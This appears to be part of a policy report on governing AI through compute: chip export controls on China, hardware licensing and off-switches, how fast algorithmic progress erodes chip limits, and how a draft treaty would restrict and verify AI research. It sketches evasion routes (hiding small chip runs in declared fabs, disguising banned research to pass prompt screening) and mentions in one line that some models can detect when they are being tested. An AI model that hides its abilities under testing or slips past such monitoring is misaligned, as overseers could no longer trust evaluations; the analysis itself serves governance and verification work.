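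The bill would be costly for the companies whose tools it covers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and the Dutch government is resisting the bill. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein think the original bill could freeze China's advanced capacity at its present level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. That seems plausible, especially for the servicing ban, because it affects machines China already owns.

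### What China can make for itself

Huawei plans to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The Taiwanese news site udn, citing the Wall Street Journal in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, puts Huawei's total for all AI chips that year at about 1.5 million, twice the 2025 total. Both outlets expect demand to exceed supply.

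Nvidia's best chips have about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, according to udn. If the comparison is with the B200, which equals about 2.3 H100s, the 750,000 new Ascends come to roughly 430,000 H100-equivalents. The world shipped that much computing power every nine days in late 2025. IFP's estimate from March 2026 was lower. It put a million H200s at about four times what China could make in a year, which implies annual Chinese output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would pass that figure with its new chip alone if it met its target, but on either estimate China makes only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power.

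#### Older tools

China has no EUV machines, so SMIC, its leading foundry, makes the Ascend 950PR with DUV. To print details too fine for a single DUV exposure, a fab exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC on comparable processes.

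It is hard for outsiders to work out how many fewer chips. udn reports that Chinese fabs made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, or 360,000 a year. At 60 chips per wafer and a yield of only 30%, 1.5 million chips would need about 83,000 wafers, less than a quarter of the total. Phone chips probably take up much of the remainder, and chips that join two large pieces of silicon would need twice as many wafers. Yields could also be far below 30%. The same number of wafers could mean very different numbers of AI chips, so a treaty could not rely on outside estimates of Chinese production.

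Chinese chipmakers plan to raise output to more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, which would require many more lithography machines. China has no proven domestic substitute for the immersion machines that SMIC uses, so the MATCH Act concentrates on those machines.

#### Memory and stockpiles

Memory may limit Chinese chip output more than processors do. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei nonetheless ships chips with HBM and does not name the supplier. It could be using stacks bought before the December 2024 controls, smuggled stacks or stacks made in China in small numbers.

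Where the stacks come from affects how long Huawei can sustain its current output. A stockpile will run out, so rising sales in 2026 would not prove that Huawei could sustain them. If the stacks come from a new Chinese production line, the bottleneck is already starting to ease. The processors from TSMC raise the same doubt, because chips that contain them count as Huawei's output but do not show what SMIC can make.

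### Has denial slowed China or hastened its self-sufficiency?

The case that controls have slowed China rests on the quantity and quality of its chips. According to udn, Bernstein estimates that China had 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025 and expects it to remain far behind in 2030. Epoch AI puts China at about 10% of the world's computing power and the United States at 72%, which is the same ratio, and its figures include chips China imported. Without the controls, TSMC could have made Huawei's best designs, and SMIC could have bought EUV machines. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman as saying that China "likely won't be able to" make its own chips for years without American and allied tools.

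The opposite argument is that controls increase demand for Chinese chips. While Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, they had little reason to accept slower ones from Huawei. The controls removed Nvidia as a competitor, and Huawei now expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, which weakens one of Nvidia's main advantages, the amount of software written for its hardware. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of China's market.

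Market share is weak evidence, however, because Chinese chipmakers can hold 90% of a market that has too few chips. The drive for self-sufficiency also began before the controls. BIS says that Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry "for decades". Beijing itself has also pushed Nvidia out. Udn reports that regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and that a vice-premier called companies that refused Chinese chips traitors. Lifting the controls now would probably not restore Nvidia's old position.

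Both accounts can be true over different periods. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese chips through 2028, but that this constraint would probably ease considerably within five years. Analysts cited by udn think China needs at least ten years, and perhaps fifty, to match existing EUV technology. So denial seems to have gained the United States several years, after which it will likely face a more capable competitor.

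A delay of that length may justify an export control. The case for denial is weaker if the goal is a universal cap later, because counting production depends on a few suppliers in several countries who can check one another, and denial encourages China to build a second supply chain that foreign suppliers cannot monitor.

### Building limits into new chips

Production rules can also require hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware that report on or limit the chip's use. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised software.

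With offline licensing, a chip needs a digital licence, which it uses up as it computes. A licence for 10^22 FLOP would keep an H100 running for 290 days at 40% of peak speed. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down, to 1% of its normal speed in one design that Ansari describes. A smuggler could still steal the chip but would have no lawful way to renew the licence.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness, as Ansari rates it | Main weakness |
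|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Count the chip's operations | Needs research and development | Owners may be able to alter the count |
| Licensing and off-switches | Stop or slow an unlicensed chip | Needs research and development | Physical attack, and theft of the licensing keys |
| Limits on networking | Keep chips from forming large clusters | Speculative | Training methods that need little communication |

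Metering could build on the H100's existing performance counters, but those are for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware. A more secure proposal is to spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes putting the AI chip and a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor would monitor everything that enters or leaves and could confirm, for example, that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version will work but concede that early ones may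 be less secure. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip's communication.

Networking limits would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips. One proposal would allow less than 1 gigabyte a second outside the group, compared with 900 for an H100's ordinary links. That limit would have ruled out large training runs a few years ago. Covenant-72B, the model trained across slow connections, suggests that it would now only make them less efficient.

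#### Security and trust

If an authority can disable chips, anyone who stole its signing keys might be able to unlock smuggled chips or withhold licences from lawful owners. CNAS warns against repeating the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency backed and which had a back door for officials. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design so that every government could check it, and would let a group of states control the rules jointly. Even so, a country might refuse to run its economy on chips that foreigners could jointly switch off.

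The protections would also have to withstand an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the secure areas that Intel built into its processors to keep out the machine's operator. Ansari suggests a lower standard, in which tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. This could work under a treaty that gives inspectors access, but it would do little against smuggling, because inspectors would not visit a smuggler's data centre.

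Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. They could spread faster if every major chipmaker adopted them at once. Older chips without the mechanisms would soon supply only a small share of the world's computing power, but they would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the mechanisms.

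### Slow effects and secret factories

A rule on production takes time to have an effect. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so after a ban on starting new wafers, roughly three months of output would still be finished, or 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the late-2025 rate. Denying fabs new tools would take longer to work, because the tools they already have can run for many years if maintained.

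Koopmanschap and Barten think a country could not build a fab for leading AI chips in secret because it would be too large and complex, although they don't test that claim in detail. Ansari thinks monitoring the construction of new fabs is already feasible. A builder would also need EUV or immersion lithography machines, and the companies that supply them would notice if one went missing, so Koopmanschap and Barten's claim seems sound for chips like the H100.

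Control over production is less secure for older chip designs. The V100, from 2017, can be made without EUV, and eight of them match the arithmetic throughput of one H100. A cluster of 8,000 V100s could reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, though it would use more electricity than an equivalent H100 cluster. Making those 8,000 chips would take only 267 wafers, assuming 60 chips per wafer and a 50% yield.

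A declared fab that processed 30,000 wafers a month could hide so few among its ordinary work without needing a secret factory, since they would make up less than 1% of one month's production. Each V100 also uses four stacks of HBM, so the owner would have to obtain 32,000 stacks, and the memory makers' sales records might reveal the project.

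## How quickly do better algorithms weaken a limit on chips?

Governments limit chips to limit what AI can do, but the amount of computing needed for a given capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. A limit that keeps a developer from training a dangerous model today might not do so in five years, even if nobody hides or smuggles chips.

### How researchers measure the fall

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If reaching a test score took 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10^23 this year, progress was fourfold. Training with 10^24 FLOP now achieves what required 4 × 10^24 a year ago, and researchers call the larger number "effective compute". Although it is called algorithmic progress, most estimates also include the effect of better training data.

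Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, a much older model. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. That works out at a two- to fivefold improvement a year. A single pair can mislead, so most estimates use many models.

The usual historical figure is about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and news articles. They started from a known formula for prediction error:

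error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other terms are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and token count for more every year, and fitted the rates to the data. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason at length.

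*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures progress using tests of ability instead of prediction error. Tests go out of date quickly, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Its main method gives an estimate of about sixfold improvement in algorithms a year, with ranges for different model families running from 2 to 50. Two other methods in the paper give 10 and 20, according to Epoch AI.

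MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly training compute requirements fall for developers matching a capability level that others have already reached. For each level of a capability index, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

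The higher figure depends heavily on the level with the highest annual rate. Rates for individual levels range from 2 to about 30,000, and leaving out the highest reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25. In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and that newer models often do more of their computing at run time, which training compute excludes. He still agreed that threefold is too low for catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall at one level over the year to September 2026.

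### Why the 2026 estimates are further apart

Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 is that algorithms, including post-training, become ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats a 2024 estimate of two to six times a year.

Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) found much slower progress. They trained small models from scratch, combining each year's published training recipe with each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. But their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they left out post-training and data generated by other models.

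A sceptical forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also gives a slow rate. Matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. The author, a self-described non-expert, attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 is about 1.9-fold a year.

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The catch-up rate matters most for a chip limit, because an evader only has to reach a level that someone has already shown is possible. Catching up can also be quicker because a newer model can be trained on an older one's outputs. There is fairly good evidence for a rate well above threefold, but only weak evidence for one as high as 60-fold.

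### How long a chip limit would last

Suppose a capability needs 10,000 H100s running for 290 days, or 10^26 FLOP. The proposed treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, which is 625 times fewer. The time until 16 are enough is:

years = log(10,000 ÷ 16) ÷ log(annual improvement)

| Estimate | Annual improvement | H100s needed after two years | Years until 16 are enough |
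|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small training runs | 1.57× | 4,100 | 14.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 280 | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 100 | 2.8 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 39 | 2.3 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 3 | 1.6 |

A limit would start to fail before the number of H100s needed fell to 16, because a physical search would probably miss a site with 1,000. The number needed would fall to 1,000 in 2.1 years if algorithms improved threefold a year, in one year at tenfold and in seven months at 60-fold.

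The calculation assumes that the evader can get the newest methods and data, still has 290 days, and can fit the model into the memory of a small cluster. Its most doubtful assumption is that algorithmic efficiency improves at a steady rate. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe, because the two designs are not very different.

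Some sources of improvement can also run out. Patel and Han point out that most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. Software that keeps chips busier can't push their use above 100% of peak.

### Would a chip limit slow the algorithms too?

If better algorithms depend on having more chips, a limit on chips would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from small Transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, which includes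 the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design for processing text. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total to about 76.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they found that the switch to early Transformers gave a 352-fold efficiency gain. A later correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Other changes brought the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, whose value depends on scale, accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings.

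The yearly rates can therefore include gains that come from building larger models. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 for small models and 100 for large ones. If developers adopted it once and then only built larger models, researchers would record another tenfold gain without any new idea. A cap on compute would stop that part of the measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

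There are reasons to be cautious about this. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the main result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Scale cannot fully explain MIRI's figures either, because they come from models that developers actually trained with less compute, although some of those models may have learned from larger ones.

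#### How much compute does research need?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that much computing in under four days, and the treaty would allow twice as many chips without registration. Patel and Han's largest runs, which were large enough to show which datasets were better, would each take about 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

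Researchers can come up with an idea on a small cluster without knowing whether it works in a large model. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at scale. Other ideas work in large models but not in small ones. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so researchers limited to small models might have dropped it.

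A chip limit would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. By how much is unknown, and Scher says nobody has publicly established how far compute holds back frontier research. Data may be the limit's weakest point, since Epoch AI thinks improved data explains recent gains better than scale does. Patel and Han suspect improved data matters less in larger models, although they trained only small ones. If they are right, an evader limited to small models would keep most of the benefit of improved data.

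AI systems that do research could speed up algorithmic progress further. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Existing estimates fall above and below this threshold, but Epoch AI thinks that most of them leave out the need to train larger models. It considers a runaway acceleration less likely for that reason, but does not rule it out. Automated researchers need chips to run on, so a limit on chips would restrict both the number of copies and the size of their experiments.

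### Catching up and pulling ahead

Better algorithms help developers with few chips reach existing capabilities and those with many chips reach new ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier, and that effective compute does not distinguish between these two effects.

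A chip limit meant to prevent a capability weakens as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to achieve it, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous when a better model exists. Restricting the leading developers can delay the first such model, but once the methods are public, the number of people who could train one grows every year.

A limit meant to preserve a lead can remain effective for longer despite better algorithms. Suppose export controls leave a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and both use the same methods. Without more chips, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or in one year if it rises tenfold. By then the leader has applied the same improvements to ten times as much compute and is still ahead. The lead may also widen because, according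 to Gundlach and colleagues, the largest gains go to whoever trains the largest models.

A constant ratio of chips gives the leader less time as algorithms improve faster. If they improved 60-fold a year, the follower would be only seven months behind. That may be enough for commercial advantage, but it leaves little time to prepare for a specific danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues that developers at the frontier can use the interval to study new capabilities and build defences before others acquire those capabilities. An export control that only delays a capability could therefore still do some good, provided that somebody uses the delay to prepare.

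### More computing at run time

A developer can also improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question (inference scaling). A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, or makes several attempts and picks one. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

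Each further gain of the same size from running a model longer usually takes several times more computing than the last. The extra time helps most where the model can check its own work, and it may not supply knowledge that a small model lacks.

Even so, a small cluster can generate many long chains of reasoning. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 100,000-token chain from a model with 70 billion parameters takes 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s could produce nearly 40,000 of these chains a day. Real systems often run at a much lower share of peak speed when generating text, but a tenth of that output would still be ample for a small group working on one hard problem.

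A training threshold does not count any of this computing. Some thresholds may also leave out part of the training, because estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. This broader count matters for reasoning models, which developers train partly by having them attempt very large numbers of problems.

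Barnett allows that a universal limit might still work despite inference scaling. If a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of computing during inference, it would need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. If a few chips are enough, the authorities would have to control inference as well as training, which is much harder.

Inference scaling makes chips a more valuable target for export controls. A follower that matches the leader's model still needs chips to run many copies of it for a long time. Denying the follower those chips could preserve the leader's advantage in using models after its advantage in training them has gone, but only if the controls also cover chips suited to inference, such as the H20.

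### Can the threshold keep falling?

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. The law journal article says any compute threshold should include a way to update it, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes letting members change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the treaty's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 within 4.2 years if algorithms become three times more efficient each year, or within two years if they become ten times more efficient. The ban would then cover runs that a university laboratory could finish in 18 days on 16 H100s. A high threshold is attractive partly because it spares academics and small companies, and that advantage disappears as the threshold falls.

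Regulators would also need a way to judge how far to lower the limit. They could test the best models trained just under it, but by the time a test revealed a new capability, a hidden developer could already be using the same methods. Estimates of annual progress range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold, so a fixed schedule of reductions would soon be much too strict or much too loose.

The authorities can lower the limit on unmonitored chips only so far. Barnett thinks control by compute will probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nvidia's RTX 4090 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in 9.4 years one such card would be enough for a capability that needs 10,000 H100s today. It would take 4.5 years at tenfold and 2.5 years at 60-fold. The card's small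 memory would probably lengthen these times. Long before then, the authorities would be registering individual servers and searching for sites that look like any other office.

An export control doesn't face the same pressure. As the exporter's own chips improve, it can even raise the limit without giving up its lead, as the United States did when it opened the way for H200 sales.

Barnett thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips. A few months is too pessimistic if algorithmic progress is threefold a year and the limit starts well below the dangerous level. It is realistic if progress is closer to 60-fold a year, or if developers can already train nearly dangerous models under the limit.

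## Can research on algorithms be restricted and checked?

Developers can make AI more capable by using more computing power or by finding better methods, so they can still make progress through better methods if chips are limited. A government that wanted the limit to remain effective would have to restrict research too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes this argument about a halt that could last decades, although it calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

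### Does a limit on chips need a limit on research?

Estimates of how fast methods improve differ widely, but all show that methods matter as well as chips. It is less certain that researchers would keep finding better methods once chips became scarce. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this on 36 methods that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they built on. For each method, Barnett added up the computing used for the experiments in the original paper. Scher's figure, that fewer than eight H100s were enough for about half of the methods, comes from this analysis.

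The experiments for the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could repeat in under two hours. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no computing in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of those still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett counted only published successes and left out failed experiments and most later tests on larger models, so the research used more compute than his figures show. But researchers with few chips would also use them more carefully and look for methods that take little compute to test. Among methods that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level the treaty prohibits, in 2028, and a cap would block much more research. But part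 of the growth probably reflects how much compute researchers had available rather than how much they needed.

Whether a limit must cover research also depends on how long it has to last. A one-year pause could work without research controls if the training limit started far enough below the dangerous level, but nobody knows where that level is. Progress can also come in jumps. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. They also worry that kinds of AI other than deep learning might need few chips from the start.

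Export controls have less need for limits on research, because the exporting country can also use better methods. A short pause might need to restrict only research that helps developers evade monitoring, such as work on training across scattered sites. That field is much smaller, but algorithms would still become more efficient each year, so the narrower rule would not be enough to sustain a halt for decades.

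### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or cut the computing needed to train it;
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the computing limits;
- better ways of making AI chips and their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip research is on the list partly because more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide. Research for particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, is exempt as long as it does not advance general abilities.

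A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member, would sort restricted research into two classes, "controlled" and "prohibited". Members would monitor controlled research and open it to review, and would stop prohibited research. In an emergency, the body's director could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Members would also have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting prohibited research, so that a project could not escape the ban by spreading its parts over several countries.

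The boundary would be hard to draw because the treaty defines research by its effects, which nobody knows before doing the experiments. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which looks like an exempt application. An official reading the research plans that year would have had little reason to stop the work.

The draft is stricter about training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The technical body would keep a list of approved methods, the AI Technique Whitelist, and American and Chinese inspectors would check before each run that the code used only those methods. Comparing code with a list is easier than predicting where a project will lead, but the list would delay harmless methods until somebody added them. The list would not apply to smaller runs, which need no approval, so researchers could still try an unlisted method for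 about a week on 16 H100s.

### Ways to check a ban

Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, examines how governments could check compliance, whatever research they decide to ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics with few resources who act from conviction. He lists 28 measures, five of which help prevent violations but don't detect them, and ranks each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

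| Target | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations | Code review by AI | Confining researchers to controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips | Checking training code for new methods | Allowing only approved models to run |
| Spread of dangerous tools | Not developing AI that can do AI research | Keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

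#### Secret projects

Whistleblowing needs no new technology and intrudes little on privacy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer asylum to informants and their families. Intelligence agencies could also intercept messages and look for chip rentals and unusual hiring. Scher expects secret research to be harder to find than a secret weapons programme, because it needs relatively few chips, and they are its only input with a notable physical presence.

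Inspectors could interview researchers, or search their offices and computers under an international warrant. Research usually leaves records, which a search might find. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand inspections at short notice, but none has used this right. The draft treaty requires the Executive Council to unanimously approve such an inspection, so the United States and China could each block a search of their own sites.

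Lie detectors rank near the bottom. If 10 of 10,000 researchers were cheating, a test that catches 80% of cheats but also flags 10% of honest people would flag 8 cheats and 999 innocent researchers. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look, but in this example fewer than one in 100 of those investigated would be guilty. The remaining measure is for national leaders to commit publicly to compliance, which might make officials more willing to report a secret project.

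#### Declared organisations

Companies that could easily break the rules would have to declare themselves. An AI system would then read their code, experiment logs and research documents and report only likely violations, so human inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. Scher ranks resident auditors second, similar to the inspectors that the US nuclear regulator has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He ranks monitoring software on work computers third, but researchers could avoid it by using their own computers. He therefore also considers secure workplaces without personal devices, which he ranks lowest for these organisations.

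Several cheaper measures would mainly prevent accidental violations. Companies could register research plans, submit results before publication, keep records for inspectors and train staff in the rules. They could also have employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research is under way, although Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent adversary. Registration makes a deliberate violation harder to excuse, because the violator must also have evaded registration.

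Inspectors could work with fabs and makers of design software to enforce the ban on chip research. They could also test AI models for unexplained improvements. Such an improvement would only be a reason to investigate, since researchers cannot predict a model's abilities well and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

#### Declared chips

Checking the code for large training runs seems particularly useful because it makes secret research less valuable even if nobody discovers the research. A group might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. Inspectors could spot the method there if they monitored all large clusters. The check fails if the group has enough hidden chips to train the final model too.

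Inspectors could also check a cluster's power draw and memory use for signs of experiments, or review training data for banned improvements. Both would be difficult if the rules allowed only some new training. Restricting chips to running approved models resembles copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

#### What an imperfect ban could achieve

A ban would discourage many people even if inspectors never checked them. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw, though he calls the figure speculative.

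With threefold annual progress in algorithms, a capability that needs 10,000 H100s would need only 16 after 5.9 years. If research effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, that would take 59 years. With tenfold annual progress, the time would rise from 2.8 years to 28. Progress would probably slow less than effort, since researchers now duplicate some of each other's work and the remaining 10% might include a well-funded government project. If a tenth of the effort still produced a third of the progress, the times would be about 18 and 8 years. Halving the limit from 16 chips to eight would add less than eight months at the threefold rate. Even an imperfect research ban could therefore be worth more than a tighter chip limit, if Scher's guess is roughly right.

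### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. The treaty's drafters counted the contributors listed for six recent models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found about 2,700. Because some companies don't publish such lists, they estimate that there are 5,000 at the leading developers. They also cite the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

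If each researcher had two interviews a year and each interviewer could conduct 200 a year, a group of 5,000 researchers would need 50 interviewers and a group of 70,000 would need 700. Ten million people would need 100,000 interviewers, so the approach depends on the relevant group being small.

The low figures count people who build frontier models, which requires access to thousands of chips. Inventing a useful method can require far fewer. FlashAttention, one of the methods on Barnett's list, came largely from researchers at Stanford University, and 16 H100s could repeat its experiments in about 27 hours. Industry still leads the field. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that companies led 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning breakthroughs of 2022. A few thousand is a plausible estimate of how many people can turn new methods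 into a leading model, but it is too low for how many might discover a new method.

A small group is also easier to keep track of after a ban. The draft treaty would monitor where former AI researchers work, and the proposal cites a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, but he also expects that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

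### What happens when AI does the research?

Interviews and head-counts depend on people doing the research. Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans were still important at the leading companies, but that the companies were working to automate human labour. He expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect.

The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025 its drafters thought those models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. If the models in use when a treaty starts can do research, that permission becomes a gap in the research ban.

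Automating research weakens the measures that work best against secret projects. A project with a few officials and a cluster of chips has hardly anyone who could inform on it, and no famous researchers whose absence would attract attention. Copying a model takes almost no resources. Even at 4% of their peak speed, 16 H100s could run some 90 copies of a model with 70 billion parameters, each producing 50 tokens a second continuously. A model of that size might not be a good researcher, and experiments would leave less chip time for running the copies.

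Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could use software to screen every prompt and answer on declared chips for banned research, as many companies already do for other forbidden uses. But users might disguise the research as permitted work, and the screening would not cover undeclared chips. Since running a model takes few chips, inspectors would have to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters.

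Scher also suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and cap its score on tests of research ability. Such limits would also make models worse at ordinary programming, and nobody can yet establish the full extent of a model's abilities. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once AI can automate their work. This is a strong reason to doubt plans that leave research controls until later.

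### Nuclear secrets and encryption

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before governments required it. In 1940 they withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made secrecy compulsory, as Mark and Scher (2025) describe in *Governing AI R&D*. Under the act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in a university or a private company, unless officials release it. Lawyers call this "born secret". Congress relaxed the act in 1954 so that industry could develop nuclear power.

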